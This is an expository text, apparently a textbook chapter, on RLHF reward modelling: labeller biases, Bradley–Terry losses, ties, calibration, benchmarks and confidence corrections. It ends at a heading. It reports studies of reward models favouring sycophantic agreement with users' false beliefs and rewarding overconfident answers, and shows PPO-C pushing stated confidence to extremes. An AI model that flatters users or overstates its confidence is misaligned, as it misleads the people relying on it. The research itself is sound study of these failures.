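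| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe") | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain emphatic certainty ("I'm 100% certain") | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedging and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, labellers chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Labellers were therefore biased against hedging, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty to plain statements.

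These differences are small, and they don't prove that hedging was the cause. A model may hedge more when its answer is poor, and labellers may have rejected the poor answer. (One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so it doesn't straightforwardly record human taste.)

Zhou and colleagues removed the first problem by testing the reward model directly. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, but cut each reply to its opening words, such as "I think it's", so that the replies could not differ in accuracy. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The penalty for hedging looks much larger than the slight bias in the data would suggest, though such fragments are unlike what a reward model normally scores.

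Penalizing a model for hedging is enough to make it sound overconfident, even if it never claims to be certain, because people treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of an AI system's answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the system or look the answer up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers.

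The overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Cautious answers scored worst, and assertive answers scored only slightly better than answers written without instructions.

### Agreeing with the user

Labellers may also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a model of the labellers' choices:

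$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr).$$

Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

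No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Answers that seemed true to GPT-4, which judged truthfulness by reading them, were also more likely to be chosen.

But users are often right, and agreeing with them is then the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases from the others with a language model that classified the user's claim, then graded how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgements matched those of a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset with labellers from five countries.

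| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, the preference for agreement is strong when a factual claim is valid and weak when a moral claim is invalid. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, though the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena shows that some voters do reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may still do harm, because a reward model can learn from it that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with false claims too.

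Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment using 266 user misconceptions, some easy to recognise and some hard. For each one, they wrote an answer that explained the mistake and another that agreed with it convincingly. Five workers judged each pair without access to the internet. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

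Flattery cannot explain these mistakes, because the workers were not the people who held the misconception. They simply found the false answer more convincing. It was a severe test, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 false answers. (They also admit that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.)

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human comparisons, and it made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the true answer contradicted the user without explaining why, it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

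### Labels without preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection: labels may not express genuine preferences at all. They argue that people have no preferences about routine factual answers, yet labellers must still respond. They add that time pressure encourages snap judgements and that forced questions produce opinions people would not otherwise offer. They draw these points from research on surveys and decisions, such as Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They did not measure how time limits or forced choices affect comparisons of factual answers.

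Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent the ratings were in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

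They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given different scores to exactly the same exchange, and judged that 25 (57%) reflected no real preference. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, 57% is not an estimate for labels in general. The result also may not apply to factual comparisons, since rating a greeting or a dangerous request from 0 to 100 is quite different from choosing between two dates.

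When two answers differ on a fact, such as whether a date is 1878 or 1879, the developer needs to know whether the labeller has found out which is right, not which one they prefer. A labeller who checks provides useful information even without a preference. Always choosing the more confident answer is a stable preference, but it gives the developer misleading information. Repeating questions would catch labellers who answer at random but miss those who always choose the more confident answer, because their choices are consistent. Hidden test pairs with a known factual error would catch both.

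### Showing labellers the sources

The main remedy has been to show labellers the evidence along with the answer. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI let a version of GPT-3 search the web and collect passages to support its answers. Contractors comparing the answers could then read those passages instead of searching for evidence themselves.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues at DeepMind divided the checking between a program and human labellers. Their system, GopherCite, marks each quotation with special syntax, and a program confirms that the words appear verbatim in the source, which rules out invented quotations. Labellers then judge whether the quotation supports the answer, so they can assess an answer about when the Tay Bridge fell without already knowing the date.

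Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on these judgements. They report large improvements from using it to choose the best of several answers and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. They also used it to decide when the system should abstain, since a low score suggests that the system has found no good evidence.

Abstention can raise the share of answers that are properly supported, but it can also discard good answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and properly supports 70 of its answers. If it instead declines the 30 questions with the lowest scores, and 20 of those had unsupported answers, then 60 of the remaining 70 answers (86%) are supported, but 10 good answers are lost. The gain depends on how well the score separates supported answers from unsupported ones. If the score were no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), the share would stay at about 70%.

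A quotation can fully support an answer that is false. A local history page might wrongly say that the bridge "fell in 1878, a few months after opening". GopherCite could quote it word for word, the program would confirm the quotation, and a labeller would correctly agree that it supports the answer. The reward model would then give the answer a high score, so GopherCite would not abstain. A quotation can also mislead when the next paragraph of its source corrects it or when better sources disagree.

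Training could make this problem worse, because one bad page is enough to support a false answer. If each of k pages independently has probability e of containing a particular error, the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1 - (1-e)^k.$$

If errors were independent and 2% of pages contained one supporting a false claim, a model searching 50 pages would have a 64% chance of finding at least one such page. Real pages copy from one another, so the actual chance may differ, but rewarding a model for finding support still encourages it to keep searching until it finds some. Labellers could counter this by judging the quality of the source and looking for opposing evidence, though this would use up some of the time that quotations save.

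Commercial assistants have superseded WebGPT and GopherCite, and they routinely search the web and link to their sources. Zhou and colleagues still used WebGPT's comparisons as one of the four datasets they examined. Language models have also taken over some of the checking, at least in research. For example, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built checks whether the user's claim is valid before it judges the answer. Many open-ended answers contain factual claims, even though Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Labellers who are comparing tone and clarity can easily miss a false claim.

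## Turning comparisons into a scalar reward

Labelling produces a list of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score that labellers perceive with some error.

### From noisy impressions to log-odds

Take two answers to one prompt, A and B, with hidden scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. A labeller forms an impression of each answer, equal to its score plus a random error, and chooses the one that makes the better impression. The error may come from the labeller's tastes or from how closely they happened to read. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If A's error is ε, then A wins whenever B's error is below ε + Δ, where Δ = r_A − r_B. Averaging over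 all values of ε, with the substitution u = e^(−ε), gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\,e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}\,e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon+\Delta)}}\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with e^r as the worth of each answer. Solving for the gap gives Δ = log[P/(1 − P)], the log-odds that a labeller chooses A. Thurstone's 1927 model differs only in assuming Gaussian errors, so it uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of σ.

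Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gaps are log(70/30) = 0.847 and log(60/40) = 0.405. These add up, so A should score 1.253 more than C and beat it in about 78% of comparisons, even if no labeller compares them directly. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval is wide, from about 66% to 86%. Thurstone's model also predicts 78%. The two models differ mainly when one side is almost certain to win. If A beat B 95% of the time and B beat C 95% of the time, C's chance against A would be 0.28% under Bradley–Terry and 0.05% under Thurstone.

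*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the early RLHF papers adopted the Bradley-Terry model without spelling out what it assumes about labellers. The model assumes that each answer has one fixed, true score, and that labellers disagree only because each misjudges that score at random. This reasonably describes people estimating the area of a circle, but it fits less well when only some labellers have looked up a date.

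### The training loss

A reward model computes r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x, and its parameters should make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{rejected}).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same loss in another form. Its gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

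$$\nabla L = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla r(x, \text{preferred}) - \nabla r(x, \text{rejected})\bigr],$$

so each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with a weight of 1 − σ(Δ).

| Gap Δ | Probability assigned to the labeller's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
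| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

When the reward model scores two responses 2 points apart, the pair has more than seven times as much influence on training if the model's ranking contradicts the human label as it does if the ranking matches. This speeds up learning when the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label has the most influence when the model had already ranked the pair correctly.

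Labels that disagree push the score gap in opposite directions, which stops it from growing forever. In the example, 70 labels push A's score up relative to B's, each with weight 1 − σ(Δ), and 30 push it down, each with weight σ(Δ). The pushes balance when σ(Δ) = 0.7, which again gives a gap of 0.847. Even at this gap, the average loss is 0.611, not far below the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score. A high loss may therefore mean only that the labellers disagree.

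Real data rarely has 100 labels per pair. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank language models, and Sun and colleagues count 130 models there, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. Reward modelling compares single answers, and most answers appear in only one comparison. An answer that won its only comparison has a win rate of 100%, so the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite.

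The method works anyway because one network computes all the scores from the text, so a comparison of two answers also changes the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true score varies smoothly enough, the differences between a neural network's scores approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. They treat the text's numerical representation as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network.

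### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the score of every answer about the Tay Bridge changes no gap between those answers, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. The same is true if every prompt gets its own constant:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine c(x), however many a developer collects. If an answer about the Tay Bridge scores 1.4 and an answer about the symbol for tungsten scores 0.9, it doesn't follow that the first is better. Both scores come from one network, so their levels aren't purely due to chance, but no labeler has compared the two answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens comparing scores across prompts to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that scores are comparable only between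 answers, or kinds of answers, that a chain of comparisons connects.

This is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning, because the policy chooses among answers to one prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best. InstructGPT's developers subtracted a single number from all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, which left the differences in score level between prompts unchanged.

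The problem becomes serious when a developer applies one cut-off to every prompt, as with GopherCite, which abstains when an answer's score is low. If a reward model has learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, a low score may mean that the answer is bad or only that every answer to that prompt scores low. The developer would have to check the cut-off against answers of known quality.

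Labellers could instead compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason against this, and argue that it would make labels more reliable because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their calculation, doubling the spread of the true scores raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. The idea is less attractive for factual questions, because a labeller would have to check two unrelated facts and then decide, for example, whether a correct date for a bridge is better than a slightly wrong account of photosynthesis.

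The unit of the scale is also a convention. The derivation fixed the size of the labellers' errors, so the model measures gaps relative to those errors. If the errors were twice as large, A would beat B in about 60% of comparisons instead of 70%, and the fitted gap would halve even though neither answer had changed.

### Rankings, ties and degrees of preference

When labellers rank several answers, most developers break the ranking into pairs and use the same loss. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a whole, as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to e^r. With C at 0, B at 0.405 and A at 1.253, the worths are 1, 1.5 and 3.5, and the ranking A, B, C has probability

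$$\frac{3.5}{3.5+1.5+1} \times \frac{1.5}{1.5+1} = 0.35.$$

Splitting the ranking into pairs instead gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.78 = 0.33, because the loss treats the three comparisons as independent even though the third follows from the other two.

Developers must also decide how to handle ties. InstructGPT's developers encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality, but then dropped the tied pairs from training. HH-RLHF didn't allow ties, so its labellers had to choose even between answers that were nearly equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored the two answers only 0.003 apart on average.

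Liu and colleagues use an extension of Bradley–Terry that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a parameter θ of at least 1, which sets how readily labellers call a tie:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}.$$

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the two answers' chances of winning. They prove that if labellers see ties this way but must pick an answer, and do so at random, the fitted gap is too small. For θ = 2 and a true gap of 1, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 16%, and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties equally gives a fitted gap of 0.90. Dropping them makes the fitted gap too large, at 1.31.

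However, the direction of the error depends on the model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) also describes Davidson's 1970 model, in which A's probability of winning divided by B's equals the ratio of their worths, even when ties are possible. If people's choices follow this model, dropping ties wastes data but doesn't distort the gaps. Human data with ties would show which model fits better, but Liu and colleagues had none and used language models to label ties.

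*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a tie as half a vote for each answer, rather than dropping ties or forcing a choice. For degrees of preference, such as "slightly better", it splits the vote in other proportions. Developers have tried at least two other ways to use degrees of preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which accompanies a public dataset from NVIDIA, multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. The last column gives the loss when a labeller marks the strongest preference and the model's gap is 1. The ordinary loss at that gap is 0.313.

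| Method | Loss | Values, from strongest preference to weakest | Loss at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.127 |
| Scaling | −m log σ(Δ) | m = 3, 2, 1 | 0.940 |
| Split vote | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.363 |

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises all three because people choose the values by hand, and it is unclear what view of human preference would justify them. It recommends ordinal regression, in which the reward gap between two responses, plus noise, falls into one of several bands, such as "much better" or "slightly better", and the model learns the boundaries from the data. Rao and Kupper's model is the simplest case, with a single middle band for ties.

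The choice of loss can determine whether a right answer scores above a wrong one. Suppose 60 hurried labellers find a confident wrong answer slightly better, while 40 who checked the date find the right answer much better. The ordinary loss weights every labeller equally, so the wrong answer scores log(60/40) = 0.405 higher. Scaling the loss by strength of preference, with a weight of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", makes the right answer score log(120/60) = 0.693 higher. But scaling only helps if the labellers who know the answer also express the strongest preferences. If the hurried labellers expressed stronger preferences than the others, scaling would increase the wrong answer's lead.

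### The network and its training

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The small layer that replaces the output layer in a reward model computes the score from the last of these lists,

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The last token is the natural place to read the score because its hidden state is the only one that can draw on the whole answer. The constant b cancels in every comparison, so the loss provides no information about it.

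During training, the network scores the two answers separately, and only the loss compares the scores. The reward model therefore can't notice that the answers give different years, as a labeller who sees both can. To give "1878" a low score, it can use only the prompt, that answer, and whatever its network retains from pretraining or has learned from other comparisons.

This means the starting checkpoint may matter for factual accuracy, since a network that never learned when the bridge fell cannot recognise the error. InstructGPT's developers found that it made little difference whether they started from GPT-3, the SFT model or a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks. All three share the same pretraining, though, so they presumably hold much the same facts. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when they used it to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. A 175-billion-parameter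 reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it took far more compute to run.

Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With more passes, a network can start to memorise which answers won. When InstructGPT's developers trained for several epochs, the loss on comparisons outside the training set quickly and clearly worsened. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect.

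Rankings can cause the same overfitting within one epoch. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. If all the pairs are shuffled together, the network trains on each answer eight separate times. When InstructGPT's developers tried this, the network overfit in a single pass. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. The network then scores each answer once instead of scoring two answers for every pair, which also takes much less computation. Each step used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

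Some developers also remove pairs whose labels look unreliable. Most pairs have only one label, which Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat as a problem in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. If 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, the loss should give 60% of the weight to A being better and 40% to B being better, but a single label puts all the weight on one of them. Collecting more labels is expensive. They calculate that, for pairs on which 30% to 70% of people would choose a given answer, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required. So they train a first reward model, discard the pairs whose two answers it scores similarly, and train again on the rest.

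GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each to test whether small gaps indicate unreliable labels. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, it gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs and matched the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, its verdicts were consistent on fewer than 40% of the pairs and matched the label less than half the time. Policies trained with the filtered data also did better, although GPT-4 also judged those results and the task concerned helpfulness and harmlessness.

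This filter could harm factual accuracy. Two answers that differ only in the year may get nearly equal scores from a first reward model that hasn't learned the date. The filter would then discard the pairs that could teach the difference and keep those in which a long, confident answer scores far above a short one. On theoretical grounds, Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers with fairly similar scores, because the estimated score gap becomes less precise as the choice approaches certainty. When one answer is obviously better, the label is more reliable but gives little information about the size of the gap.

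### What the score means

The gap between two scores estimates the log-odds that labellers like those in the dataset, working under the same conditions, would prefer one answer to the other, not the log-odds that the answer is true. Suppose a confident answer giving the wrong year, 1878, beats a hedged answer giving the correct year, 1879, in 60% of comparisons. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores the wrong answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. More data of the same kind won't correct the order and will only make it more certain, as the standard error of the gap falls from about 0.20 with 100 comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000.

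*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label also doesn't record why the labeller chose one answer over the other. In the example, the labellers may have liked the confidence or believed the year, but the reward difference is 0.405 either way.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result of this kind. It separates what labellers would prefer after careful thought from the attention they pay and from their default leaning when they pay little. In its model,

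$$\text{log-odds of the choice} = \text{attention} \times \text{considered gap} + \text{default leaning}.$$

Labellers might, on reflection, rate the wrong answer 1 point below the right one, but give that difference only half its weight because of inattention and add 0.905 in favour of the wrong answer because it sounds confident. The log-odds of choosing the wrong answer are then 0.5 × (−1) + 0.905 = 0.405. Fully attentive labellers with no bias towards confidence, who truly valued the wrong answer 0.405 points more, would choose it just as often. Neither a larger network nor more labels can separate these explanations, so a developer needs other evidence, such as hidden test pairs with a known error.

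Lambert's textbook describes outcome reward models, which have nearly the same architecture as pairwise reward models but learn from answers marked correct or incorrect. Their score estimates the log-odds that an answer is correct, and σ converts it to a probability. Because each label applies to one answer rather than a pair, adding a constant to the scores for one prompt would change the loss, so scores for different prompts are comparable. Training these models requires a person or program to identify which answers are correct.

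### Cycles and divided labellers

Lambert doubts that a single number can represent a person's preferences. He cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a numerical utility can represent preferences that obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He thinks the preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms, because they change over time and with context and can be circular.

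Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers care most about accuracy and rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third care most about detail and rank them B, C, A, and a third care most about tone and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

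If the developer leaves out one of the three pairs, the fit becomes misleading. With only A–B and B–C pairs, each gap is log 2 = 0.693, A ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time when it really wins a third. With only B–C and C–A pairs, A ranks last. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developer sampled. It instead models the preference between two answers directly, without scoring each one separately, and looks for a policy whose answers no other policy's answers would beat on average.

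Sun and colleagues defend scores on more practical grounds. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly, and a Bradley–Terry fit is one of several ways to learn a ranking. They suggest a simpler method, an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. This defence works for choosing among finished answers. It is weaker for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of a score difference determines how far the policy will move to gain it. It also doesn't help when preferences form a cycle, because there is no correct ranking to learn. Cycles should be rare, though, when a question has one correct date and labellers check it.

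Divided labellers are probably the more common problem for facts. A 60–40 split could mean that everyone is unsure, or that 60% always choose one answer and 40% always the other, and the Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same score gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average score and a spread, which represents how much people differ about it. Comparisons alone cannot determine both numbers, so the method adds two fixed standards, called anchors, and uses the probability that the answer clears each one. If 84% of people think an answer clears a standard at 0 and 50% think it clears one at 1, the average must be 1 and the spread about 1.

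A large spread would alert the developer to the disagreement, but the remedy depends on its cause. Suppose 30% of labellers check the date and always choose the correct answer, 1879, while the other 70% don't check and choose the confident wrong answer, 1878, six times out of seven. The wrong answer then wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.405 higher. The gap shrinks as more labellers check, and reaches zero when five twelfths of them (about 42%) do. Above that share, the correct answer scores higher, even if most labellers don't check.

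## Testing and correcting the reward model

The simplest test of a reward model is to count how often it gives the labeller's preferred answer the higher score on comparisons that weren't used to train it. Sharma and colleagues reported that a 52-billion-parameter reward model did so about 71% of the time on HH-RLHF, which sounds poor for a choice between two options.

No reward model can predict labellers' choices with 100% accuracy, because labellers disagree. The best it can do is side with the majority on every pair. Suppose two people agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study did on summaries. If every pair splits people 84 to 16, two of them agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, and siding with the majority is right 84% of the time. If people split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest, siding with the majority is right only 73% of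 the time. On data like this, a reward model with 71% accuracy may have little room to improve.

The held-out pairs have to come from prompts the reward model never trained on. Randomly splitting the pairs from one ranking would put the same answers in both the training and test sets. Even with separate prompts, the test only measures agreement with labellers, including agreement with their mistakes.

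### Predicted and observed preferences

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so developers need another check for the size of the gap between scores. A reward model that scores one answer 2.2 points above another predicts that 90% of labellers will choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers can group held-out pairs with similar predictions and compare each group's prediction with the labellers' choices, just as ECE compares confidence with accuracy.

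Suppose labellers chose the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time when the reward model predicted 90%, and 63% of the time when it predicted 75%. The score gaps between answers are then twice as large as they should be, and halving all the scores corrects both predictions without changing the model's accuracy. The error matters in reinforcement learning because doubling the score gaps doubles the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

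Like accuracy, this check measures agreement with labellers, not with the facts.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the size of gaps in another way. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and 102 of them, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. On these prompts, a reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the margin between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a policy to stop saying "green".

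### Right and wrong facts

RewardBench 2 also has 475 prompts that test factuality. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model must give the accurate one the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Some answers are ordinary model outputs, and others come from models with hidden instructions to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer separately, and Malik and colleagues kept it only if the judges agreed.

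The table lists some published scores. The judges are language models that read the answers and rate them or choose between them, instead of producing a score from a trained final layer.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | Judge | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Reward model | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% | 76.5% |
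| Allen Institute reward model (Llama-3.1-70B) | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4% | 77.7% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Skywork model first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with the top five models within about 5 points of each other.

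The model's score of 84.6% means it failed on 15.4% of prompts, each time ranking at least one of the three wrong answers above the correct one. Its accuracy on single pairs is therefore between 84.6% and 94.9%. That is well above the 71% on HH-RLHF, presumably because the benchmark leaves out pairs on which reasonable people differ.

The test has two weaknesses. If both judges share a false belief, the benchmark penalizes a reward model for favouring the correct answer. The answers to a prompt can also differ in much more than one fact. An answer written under instructions to include errors may read differently from an ordinary one, and a reward model could rank the two correctly from that difference alone. A stricter test would use pairs that are identical except for one false detail, like the hidden pairs for testing labellers.

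Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that more than one pass through the data sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice.

### The same answer with a different confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence alone changes a reward model's score. They took nearly 3,000 pairs from the original RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and added a prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 10. They then appended random numbers to the answers, such as "Confidence: 8", with 7 to 10 counting as high and 0 to 3 as low. There were four versions of the test:

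- the original pairs, with no confidence scores;
- the preferred answer with low confidence against the rejected answer with high confidence;
- the preferred answer against itself, with high and low confidence;
- the rejected answer against itself, with high and low confidence.

The percentages below come from their published counts. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. Tulu-2-DPO is a policy trained with DPO, and its token probabilities can also serve as a score. Leng and colleagues used the Llama-3 reward model in their training runs. The last row gives its results after a correction described below.

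| Reward model | Preferred answer wins, no confidence scores | Preferred answer wins, low against high | High confidence wins, preferred answer | High confidence wins, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, corrected | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |

An ideal reward model would score 100% in the third column of figures and 0% in the fourth, since high confidence is appropriate only for a good answer. ArmoRM and the Llama-3 reward model gave high confidence the better score almost regardless of the answer's quality. Adding a random number at the end cut ArmoRM's success rate from 92% to 41%. Tulu-2-DPO had a much weaker bias toward high confidence but still hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones.

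### Two corrections

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, continues training an existing reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. Its loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(\text{preferred, high}) - r(\text{preferred, low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(r(\text{rejected, low}) - r(\text{rejected, high})\bigr).$$

The loss only trains the network to raise the score for high confidence on the preferred answer and lower it for high confidence on the rejected answer, without ever comparing the two answers.

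How large should that bonus be? If an answer of some kind is the preferred one with probability q, the loss is lowest when

$$r(\text{high}) - r(\text{low}) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

PPO-M therefore ties confidence to the chance that labellers prefer an answer. If the plain "1878" wins 60% of its comparisons, the best-fitting bonus for stating it with high confidence is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The method needs no verified answers, which Leng and colleagues present as an advantage, but it can therefore reward confidence in a wrong answer that labellers prefer.

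PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here r̂ is the score of the bare answer, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2. The threshold r̄ is a running average of past scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards the average of each new batch. With r̄ at 1.0, the rewards for a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer would be:

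| Score of the bare answer | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The adjustment is linear in s, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 10. When an answer is expected to score even slightly above average, stating 10 maximizes the expected reward. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. PPO-C also applies its threshold across prompts, whose scores may not be comparable. If every answer to a prompt scores low, PPO-C would reward low confidence even in the right answer.

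### Results on Llama-3 and Mistral

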